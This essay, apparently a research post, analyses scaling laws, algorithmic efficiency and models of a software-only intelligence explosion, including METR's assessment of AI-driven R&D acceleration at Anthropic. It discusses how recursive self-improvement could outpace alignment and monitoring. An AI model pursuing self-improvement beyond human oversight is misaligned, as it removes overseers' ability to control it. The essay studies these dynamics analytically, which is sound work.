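Compute requirements appear to rise so steeply partly because of which quantity is being halved. Ord told 80,000 Hours that halving the remaining error takes a million times the compute, which follows from Kaplan's formula for the total loss. By Chinchilla's formula, no amount of compute could halve the Chinchilla model's loss of 1.94 nats, because half of that is below the minimum loss the formula allows. Halving only the reducible loss, the part above that minimum, takes 91 times the compute. Ord notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. By Chinchilla's formula, an increase of that size removes nearly half of the reducible loss.

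A factor of ninety-one is still large. But loss is an average over everything in the text, including details that don't matter to the user. Kosoy points out that a model's loss depends on matching the source's spelling and style as well as its facts. An agent trained directly to succeed at a task wouldn't have to imitate all of that, so she expects a well-designed one to need far fewer resources. Reinforcement learning already trains current models partly for task success.

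The claim that intelligence grows as the logarithm of compute avoids this objection, because it starts from benchmark scores. However, a logarithm is only one way to describe those scores. Suppose the chance $p$ of solving a task follows the S-shaped curve that *Intelligence Scales as the Logarithm of Compute and Data* assumes. The odds of success are then

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{C}{C_{1/2}}\right)^{q},\qquad q = \frac{\log_{10} 81}{w},$$

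where $C_{1/2}$ is the effective compute that gives an even chance, and $w$ is the number of tenfold increases needed to go from 10 to 90 percent. (The odds rise from 1/9 to 9 over that range, a factor of 81.) With the essay's typical width of one, $q$ is about 1.9, so the odds of solving a given task grow almost as the square of compute.

| Increase in effective compute | Gain in IQ, by the essay's conversion | Increase in the odds of solving a given task |
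|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 15 points | 3.8 times |
| 10 times | 50 points | 81 times |
| 100 times | 100 points | 6,600 times |

The middle and right-hand columns describe the same curves, although returns look poor in the first and excellent in the second. The essay's author accepts that any scale that preserves the order of scores is valid, and prefers the logarithm because it gives benchmark curves similar shapes and widths. That is a reasonable choice for a graph, but it can't establish how much an extra 50 points would help with research, which depends on how many useful problems become solvable over that range. In the comments, the author calls those returns hard to estimate.

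A commenter also objects that the similar widths may result from how people design benchmarks. Designers avoid tests that models already pass, and they mix easy and hard questions so that the test stays useful for longer. Benchmark curves might therefore look much the same however fast AI was improving.

The essay's comparison between people creates another difficulty. By its conversion, the 90 IQ points between the low and high ends of the human range correspond to about 60 times the effective compute. Human brains differ less than twofold in size, so most of the difference must come from something else. The author suggests more efficient algorithms, better training, better genetic starting points, or a larger share of the brain devoted to abstract thought. If that is right, intelligence can increase a good deal without more raw compute. The essay also sets aside inventions that changed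 the slope, such as the transformer, but the main dispute is whether such inventions can happen again.

High running costs are a more practical obstacle, and they can fall. Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), accepts an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed to run a model of a given quality by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a $1 billion task would cost about $1 million after six years, even without cheaper chips. He attributes most of the fall to small models trained on the output of larger ones, so the trend may depend on the largest models continuing to improve.

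### Does past failure predict future failure?

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues, in reply to a critic, that if neural networks had huge potential left, someone should have found it in the past 40 years. Byrnes answers that simple ideas can go undiscovered for a long time. People took decades to put wheels on suitcases and to work out a clear theory of cause and effect. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that was still unresolved when he wrote.

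An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November 2026. It shows that a long record of human failure can be a poor guide to what people will achieve with AI, though one success doesn't imply that a better learning algorithm is within reach. The proof also weakens a different claim in *Foom & Doom 1*, that language models will help find the next paradigm only in the way that search engines and software libraries do.

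The record of failure to improve exponents is much shorter than 40 years. Researchers could hardly try to improve the scaling exponents of language models before they had measured them, and systematic measurements for deep networks date from about 2017. Much of the work since then had other aims. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes breaks down a 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 between 2019 and 2026, from about $43,000 to $73. His rough guess is that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better data 8, better use of the hardware 2.5, and better learning algorithms only 5. A great deal of engineering effort goes into keeping larger clusters of chips busy, which cannot change an exponent.

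The blogger Scott Alexander adds a commercial reason in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). As long as larger language models keep improving, a laboratory takes a risk by using its compute for something else.

But researchers have compared many variants of the transformer at several scales, and laboratories had a strong incentive to find an improvement that grew quickly with compute. The lack of clear successes is therefore good evidence that small changes to a transformer rarely improve its exponent much. It is weak evidence about methods that differ more from the transformer, because few have been well funded or carefully tuned at scale.

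Byrnes uses the same record to support his own position. He estimates that the gain from better learning algorithms since 2018 is probably less than tenfold, excluding the transformer and the corrected split between parameters and data. He infers that researchers usually get close to the best efficiency of a given approach quite quickly. If so, current methods may be near their ceiling while a different approach has a much higher one.

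### Does a possible better curve mean a fast one?

Showing that a steeper curve is possible gives no date for its discovery. The forecasts have to come from somewhere else, and the available methods are crude. Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted $T$ years has a chance of

$$\frac{T}{T+x}$$

of lasting at least $x$ more. The transformer is nine years old. Setting the formula to one half gives even odds of an equally important invention within nine years, and setting it to three quarters gives a 25 percent chance within three. For an advance as important as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the same calculation gives 25 percent within about five years.

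This is a sensible answer for someone who knows only the age of the transformer. The formula includes no information about how hard the problem is or how many people are working on it. An invention could also be as important as the transformer without improving the exponent. (Reasoning models made a large difference to ability without changing pretraining loss.)

Alexander thinks a new paradigm would continue from where language models stopped and progress at the same rate. A laboratory with enough chips could scale up a new method much faster than anyone scaled the transformer. But there is no particular reason for the rate to stay the same, because a method with a different exponent would improve by a different amount with the same chips. He also assumes that someone has already proposed a working replacement, and that laboratories would find it after a few months of confusion.

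Other people who expect new methods disagree widely about timing. Byrnes guessed in 2025 that human-level AI was probably 5 to 25 years away. Kosoy expects it later than Yudkowsky or Christiano because she thinks important ideas are missing. Ord's median estimate for AI that transforms the world is 2038, with an 80 percent range from about three years away to more than a hundred.

### Have forecasts of a plateau held up?

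Several prominent researchers want other methods because they expect larger language models to stop producing worthwhile gains. This claim is about present methods and can be true even if intelligence has no general limit. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says that AI is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers," according to the publication Transformer. Yann LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, is working on systems that predict abstract features of the world instead of individual words or pixels. So far, these systems can simulate the results of actions only for fairly short and specific tasks.

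Sara Hooker, the head of Adaption Labs, made a stronger claim in February 2026. "Scaling laws are broken now," she told The Indian Express (*Making models bigger won't get us far, AI must adapt like humans*, 2026). She said developers could no longer get gains by scaling up the transformer. In the same interview, though, she allowed that pretraining might still bring some gains, and said her disagreement with Anthropic's Dario Amodei was about whether anyone would quadruple the size of their model in the next year.

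Gwern points out in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* that returns to scaling have always diminished. They would be disappointing only if they were worse than the known power laws predict. The loss histories that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published in late 2026 give no sign of that. OpenAI's losses began to fall faster in February, the month of Hooker's interview, and Anthropic's kept falling. But both histories track loss over time rather than against compute, so they can't show directly whether the power law held. Better data and methods may have produced much of the improvement, in which case Hooker could still be right about model size.

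Her other forecast has been more accurate. She expected reinforcement learning and extra computation at run time to give a higher return than larger models, and both have clearly raised ability at a given pretraining loss. LeCun's statement that simply scaling up language models won't produce human-level AI is harder to test, because developers no longer rely on scale alone.

In July 2026, Ord was impressed by AI's disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but noted that current systems hadn't shown they could choose important questions or start new branches of mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't settle that point, since a person posed the question in 1859. But it is strong evidence against the view that present methods had already reached their limit.

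### Which claims survive?

With present methods, each further cut in reducible loss takes a large multiple of effective compute, and minor changes to the transformer are unlikely to alter this much. Some knowledge also requires slow experiments. Supporters of a limit are right about these facts, but the facts don't establish a limit for every possible learner. To infer one, supporters have to assume that one family of methods represents all of them, and treat a choice of measurement scale as a fact about intelligence.

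Byrnes and Kosoy are right that a different method could follow a different curve. People's ability to learn skills from little data is some evidence for this, although inherited knowledge might explain part of their advantage. The claims that such a method is close, needs only a gaming graphics card, or will arrive suddenly each need separate evidence, and so far there is very little.

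## How would each kind of gain change the speed of takeoff?

AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI, so a better method can speed up the search for the next one. In a post that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Boaz Barak of OpenAI describes a loop in which clever ideas lower the loss and models with a lower loss come up with better ideas. If this loop accelerated progress with a fixed stock of chips, the result would be a software-only takeoff, often called a software intelligence explosion.

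### The feedback loop

The usual model assumes that AI does all of the research. Let $I$ be the total research effort so far and $A$ the efficiency of the methods, so that effective compute is $A$ times physical compute. Research raises efficiency according to

$$A \propto I^{r}.$$

The returns parameter, $r$, is the number of times efficiency doubles when total effort doubles. With $r = 2$, doubling all the research ever done would make methods four times as efficient. This creates a feedback loop because better methods let the same chips do more AI research. When $A$ doubles, so does the speed of research.

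Each doubling of efficiency requires total effort to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$, but it also doubles the speed of research. So each doubling takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the second takes $6 \times 2^{1/r-1}$ months.

| $r$ | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 20 months | 7.2 years | 27 years |
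| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.8 months | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 1.5 months | 8 days | 1.7 years |

If $r$ is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than research speeds up, so progress keeps slowing but never stops. If $r$ is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. At $r = 1.2$, the formula implies infinitely many doublings within 4.6 years, so some limit outside the formula must end the process.

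The takeoff model does not define "efficiency" precisely. Suppose a new method reaches the old loss with a sixteenth of the training compute, and the saving splits evenly between parameters and tokens. The trained model is then a quarter of its former size, so the same chips can run about four times as many copies, rather than sixteen. The laboratory could instead spend its whole training budget on a smarter model, but nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a smarter one would equal.

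### Is r above 1?

Researchers estimate $r$ from historical data by dividing the number of times efficiency doubled over some period by the number of times total research effort doubled. Davidson and Houlden (2025) use values from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle, in their Forethought report *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* The loops these values produce range from one that dies out almost at once to one faster than any in the table.

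*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds the same uncertainty in estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. All of the estimates put substantial probability on values above 1. But the paper argues that the data are weak, that the models behind the estimates are misspecified, and that targeted experiments are the best way forward.

The estimates of $r$ rely on Ho and colleagues' figure for language models, a threefold gain in efficiency each year, which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider too low. Epoch AI now guesses that the gain is about tenfold a year once training after pretraining is included, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50, and says this should raise $r$ several-fold. But $r$ is defined in doublings, so going from threefold to tenfold multiplies it by only $\ln 10/\ln 3$, or about 2.1, if the estimate of research effort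 stays the same. That would raise an estimate of 1.2 to 2.5.

### How far away is the limit?

Davidson and Houlden guess that efficiency could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI becomes able to do all AI research. They use the human brain as their reference point and rely little on scaling laws. Davidson asked various people how methods could improve on the brain's efficiency and how large each gain might be, then had others review the results. One reviewer mentioned that there might be further fundamental improvements, so Davidson allowed for those too.

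Davidson calls these estimates "especially speculative". He also accepts that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range in the report's simulations, and that a wider range would make very dramatic takeoffs more likely.

The distance to the limit affects the size of a takeoff more than its timing. Six orders of magnitude are about 20 doublings, and sixteen are about 53. In the table's row for $r = 1.2$, the first 20 doublings take a little over four years and the next 33 take five months. At $r = 0.7$, 20 doublings would take more than five centuries, so a limit that far off would make no practical difference.

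The same distances look much shorter when measured in loss. With Chinchilla's exponent, a millionfold increase in effective compute removes 88 percent of the reducible loss, and an increase of sixteen orders of magnitude removes 99.7 percent. We can't tell from the exponent whether removing the last few percent would add a little ability or a lot.

Davidson and Houlden combine their ranges to estimate about a 60 percent chance that a software-only takeoff would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten.

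### With a fixed stock of chips

A better coefficient contributes to the feedback loop as in the model, with each new discovery multiplying effective compute. A software-only takeoff through better coefficients therefore needs a long series of discoveries that don't overlap much.

A better exponent gives a one-time gain, and its size depends on how much compute the laboratory already has. In the earlier example, the compute exponent rises from 0.15 to 0.18 and the two methods are equal at $10^{20}$ FLOP. The gain is equivalent to 4 times the compute for a laboratory whose runs use $10^{23}$ FLOP and 16 times for one whose runs use $10^{26}$. After that, the higher exponent adds nothing more by itself if the laboratory gets no new chips.

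But one jump can speed up research for a long time. At $r = 0.7$, where the loop is fading, a jump that made research sixteen times faster would cut the next doubling from six months to 11 days. Later doublings would still get slower, but the doubling time would need about 16 months to climb back to six months. Efficiency would double nine more times in that period, compared with just over twice without the jump. If the jump made research only four times faster, because it made models cheaper to run but no smarter, there would be nearly five doublings in 13 months instead of nearly two. A coefficient gain of the same size would have the same effect. A loop with $r$ below 1 can therefore still produce a burst of very fast progress after one large discovery.

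The higher exponent also means that each later gain that halves the compute needed is equivalent to multiplying the old method's compute by 2.3. If the speed of research depends on effective compute measured in the old units, $r$ is in effect 1.2 times as high. An $r$ of 0.9 becomes 1.08, so a loop that would have faded accelerates instead. This doesn't happen if the laboratory uses the later gains only to run more copies of an equally good model.

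The formula becomes hard to believe for much larger changes in the exponent. Tripling the exponent from 1/6 to 1/2, Liu's most optimistic case, would give a trillionfold gain at $10^{26}$ FLOP if the curves crossed at $10^{20}$. That would cover much or all of the room for improvement that Davidson and Houlden estimate is left before the limit. Either such a slope would flatten well before that point, or the people interviewed about the limit overlooked something.

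### With a growing stock of chips

If chips keep multiplying, an $r$ below 1 no longer means that progress fades. Let $g$ be the number of times effective compute doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of chips. One of those doublings comes from the chips themselves. The rest come from research, which adds $r$ doublings for every doubling of total effort, and total effort ends up growing as fast as effective compute does. So $g = 1 + rg$, which gives

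$$g = \frac{1}{1-r}.$$

Now raise the exponent by a factor $p$, here 1.2, and keep measuring in the old method's units. Every doubling from chips or research counts $p$ times, so

$$g = p\,(1 + rg)\quad\Rightarrow\quad g = \frac{p}{1-pr}.$$

| $r$ | Doublings of effective compute per doubling of chips, old exponent | With a 20 percent higher exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
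| 0.7 | 3.3 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | no steady rate: progress accelerates |

A single coefficient gain, however large, raises the level of effective compute and speeds progress for a while, but growth then returns to its old rate, $g$. The exponent gain raises $g$ for as long as chips keep arriving. The increase is more than 20 percent because the feedback loop amplifies the gain, and at $r = 0.7$ the growth rate more than doubles. These long-run rates assume that AI does all of the research, so they would overstate the effect while people still do much of it.

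### Would past progress have happened without more chips?

The historical estimates of $r$ assume that research produced every gain in efficiency, but some of those gains came from running the same methods on more compute. According to Forethought, efficiency doubles about every 13 months when compute is held at $10^{18}$ FLOP, rather than about every 7 months. The same research therefore produces about half as much progress on a log scale.

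Almost all of what remains comes from one event, the replacement of LSTMs by transformers. Forethought says the doubling time becomes vastly longer without it. The gains that Gundlach and colleagues treat as independent of scale multiply to about 2.6 over eight years, or one doubling about every six years. Starting from the middle estimate of 1.2, the effect on $r$ is large.

| Correction | $r$ |
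|---|---|
| None | 1.2 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 2.5 |
| Only gains available at $10^{18}$ FLOP count | 0.6 |
| Both of these | 1.3 |
| Only gains at $10^{18}$ FLOP, without the transformer | 0.1 |

The bottom row understates progress because it leaves out better data, everything that happens after pretraining, and the most important discovery of the period. The other rows treat progress as steady, although the history includes one or two enormous jumps. That history is too short to show how often jumps of that size occur.

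The more important objection is that $10^{18}$ FLOP is a tiny amount. A leading laboratory's large runs use roughly $10^{25}$ to $10^{26}$ FLOP. Epoch AI notes that the total gain over LSTMs exceeds 20,000-fold when extrapolated to $10^{23}$ FLOP. A laboratory that owned enough chips for such runs in 2017, and never bought more, would have gained nearly the full benefit of the same discoveries. Progress at $10^{18}$ FLOP is therefore slow mainly because the amount of compute is small, not because it is constant.

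This doesn't make a takeoff on today's chips likely. A laboratory that uses transformers and splits its compute well already has those gains at its present scale, so it would have to find new ones. The likelihood of takeoff depends mainly on how quickly it could find them at $10^{26}$ FLOP, which the experiments at $10^{18}$ FLOP don't measure.

Forethought therefore does not draw a one-sided conclusion. Past progress at constant compute was slower than people thought, which is a reason to expect less from research alone. But if each level of compute makes a new set of methods worthwhile, the past is a worse guide to the future in general. If a takeoff began after training runs had reached $10^{32}$ FLOP, there might be many methods to find that are useless at $10^{27}$.

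### Progress from better data

Better data may have contributed more to efficiency gains than better algorithms. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, it would have risen about a millionfold between them, yet the two networks are fairly similar. Over the same period, developers switched to heavily processed and often synthetic text, and they now spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

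If data drove much of the progress, the shortage of chips would slow takeoff less. Epoch AI suggests that AI might bring about a takeoff just by building better practice tasks. It thinks data explains the past year's progress better than scale-dependent algorithms do, because ability rose without much growth in training compute. Better data could also change the slope, so the two explanations can overlap.

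Some gains from data can't keep the loop going for long, however. DistilBERT, a small model distilled from a larger one, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with about 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. That thirtyfold reduction leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, and the student didn't surpass its teacher. Distillation reproduces existing ability with much less compute, so it gives a laboratory more AI researchers, but the best of them are no better than before.

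### Can small experiments find a better exponent?

A fixed stock of chips limits how many full-size experiments a laboratory can run. gw (2026), a pseudonymous commenter, reports in *gw's Shortform* that outside estimates put the length of the largest training runs at three to four months. A laboratory that used all its chips for one such run at a time could test three or four ideas a year at full size, however many brilliant AI researchers it had.

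Forethought argues that large experiments make scale-dependent methods easier to notice. A new method may only narrowly beat a carefully tuned old one in a small test, but its advantage in a large test is so wide that even a clumsy version wins. If nobody had invented the transformer before 2026, a badly built one might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, and researchers would still notice it. More compute therefore partly replaces a researcher's judgement about which ideas deserve another try.

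Yet researchers who look for a change in slope can detect it at small scale. Between $10^{18}$ and $10^{20}$ FLOP, an exponent of 0.15 divides the reducible loss by 2.0 and an exponent of 0.18 divides it by 2.3. If both methods start at Chinchilla's loss for $10^{18}$ FLOP, they end about 0.12 nats apart, which a few careful runs can detect. Three runs at $10^{18}$, $10^{19}$ and $10^{20}$ FLOP use $1.1 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP in total, so a laboratory could test about 900,000 ideas this way with the compute for one run at $10^{26}$ FLOP. It could then try the best hundred at $10^{22}$ FLOP with another 1 percent of that compute, and the best one at $10^{24}$ FLOP with 1 percent more.

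This search would produce many false leads, because poor tuning and a wrongly assumed floor both distort slopes, as the comparisons of optimisers showed. But tuning is repetitive work with a clear score, so automated researchers should be good at it. It's plausible that laboratories have missed exponent gains because they lacked the people to test every unpromising idea at several sizes. If so, automated research could find more of these gains in its first years than the past record implies.

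Other methods show no sign of working in small models. A model learns from reinforcement only if it sometimes succeeds, so Forethought thinks reasoning training works very poorly below a certain scale. Epoch AI says reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2. Tiny runs would not have revealed its value, so a laboratory looking for the next such method has to experiment near the scale where it starts to work.

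The need for compute also affects policy. Forethought discusses a proposed treaty that would cap training runs at $10^{24}$ FLOP and restrict research, on the grounds that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. If most of that fall depends on growing compute, the cap would work better than its designers expected. The opposite plan, letting runs grow from $10^{26}$ to $10^{32}$ FLOP by 2035 while holding back new methods, looks harder because, with the 20 percent higher exponent, a millionfold increase in compute brings an extra sixteenfold gain without any new discovery.

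Epoch AI leans against a full takeoff because it expects strong compute bottlenecks and thinks ways around them are probably hard to find. It still gives about a 15 percent chance to something as extreme as five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year.

### Anthropic's doubled pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the first detailed look at the loop inside a leading company. METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed the company's staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

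Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on its capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's overall judgement that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise its researchers. Some forecasters expected a smaller increase. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

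METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the present acceleration. It attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but stresses that this number is very uncertain. People still direct the research, and AI mostly assists them.

If training compute kept growing at its old rate, software progress must have more than doubled in speed for the overall rate of progress to double. Suppose the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, and Anthropic's training compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, the rate for notable models. Then software progress would have to be 2.6 times as fast as before if methods used to improve tenfold a year, and 3.3 times as fast if they used to improve threefold. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus,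 speaking personally, also thinks compute efficiency accounts for a very large part of the acceleration.

Even so, we can't infer $r$ from METR's finding. In the feedback model, the growth rate of efficiency is $r$ times the current speed of research divided by all the research done so far. If AI help doubles the speed of research, progress doubles too, whether $r$ is 0.4 or 3.6. The difference appears only later. If $r$ is low, the same help produces less and less progress as the easy ideas run out, while if $r$ is high, progress keeps speeding up even without new chips or staff. One year of data, collected while the number of chips was still growing, isn't enough to tell whether $r$ is low or high.

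Some of the evidence is also weak or missing. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with access to the best internal model felt about 12 times as productive. METR gave little weight to these informal polls. A person who writes code 12 times faster may also still wait as long for a training run. METR warns that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate real progress, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

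Large-scale reinforcement learning could instead have doubled the slope by itself if it reached Anthropic late, as nostalgebraist suspects. The change appears in public scores even when internal models are excluded. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* had already found that progress on three of four measures of ability sped up when reasoning models arrived. The reinforcement learning explanation fits the timing of the break well, and METR agrees that causes other than AI's own contribution probably played a large part in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's view that AI accounts for most of the acceleration by October 2026, but Anthropic removed the pages that contain much of the support for that view.

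A switch to reinforcement learning raises the slope once, after which scores should rise in a straight line, while a feedback loop should keep making the slope steeper. METR saw no sign of a serious shortage of ideas, compute or data over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about particular bottlenecks several times during the assessment and isn't confident in the conclusion.

### OpenAI's saved-up gains

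OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before, which looks like an even clearer case of acceleration. But *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki that made the losses public, attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. AI has still made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models.

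The commenter gw suggests a plausible history. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the base model of March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. Once the company had fixed its pretraining, it could apply all of those ideas at once, on chips it had not been able to use well before. Five or six months separated that model from the base of GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for one or two larger runs. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks any other explanation has to improve on it.

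On this account, much of the steep stretch comes from a supply of coefficient gains and unused compute that will run out. The account also shows how scale-dependent methods might behave. Ideas that accumulate over years of small experiments can all improve results within months once a laboratory trains at a larger scale, and from outside this is hard to distinguish from a feedback loop.

Pachocki expects the loop to matter soon. He thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the sudden run of results in mathematics, is conceivable "as soon as 2027". He notes that deep learning researchers have often missed simple insights for years. He also doubts that alignment and monitoring work would progress fast enough to make the full acceleration safe to use. Kaplan likewise writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

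The comparison with mathematics is strongest for finding ideas and weakest for checking them. A proof checker can confirm a proof soon after a model writes it, but testing a new pretraining method takes a series of runs to measure its slope and then a large run to show that the slope holds. Pachocki acknowledges that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does. Many candidates for a better exponent, such as Liu's two-stage output layer, take little compute to test at small scale, so a model with good ideas could try thousands of them in a few weeks. The successful methods would still reach the strongest models only as fast as laboratories can train those models, unless the methods also shorten the training runs.
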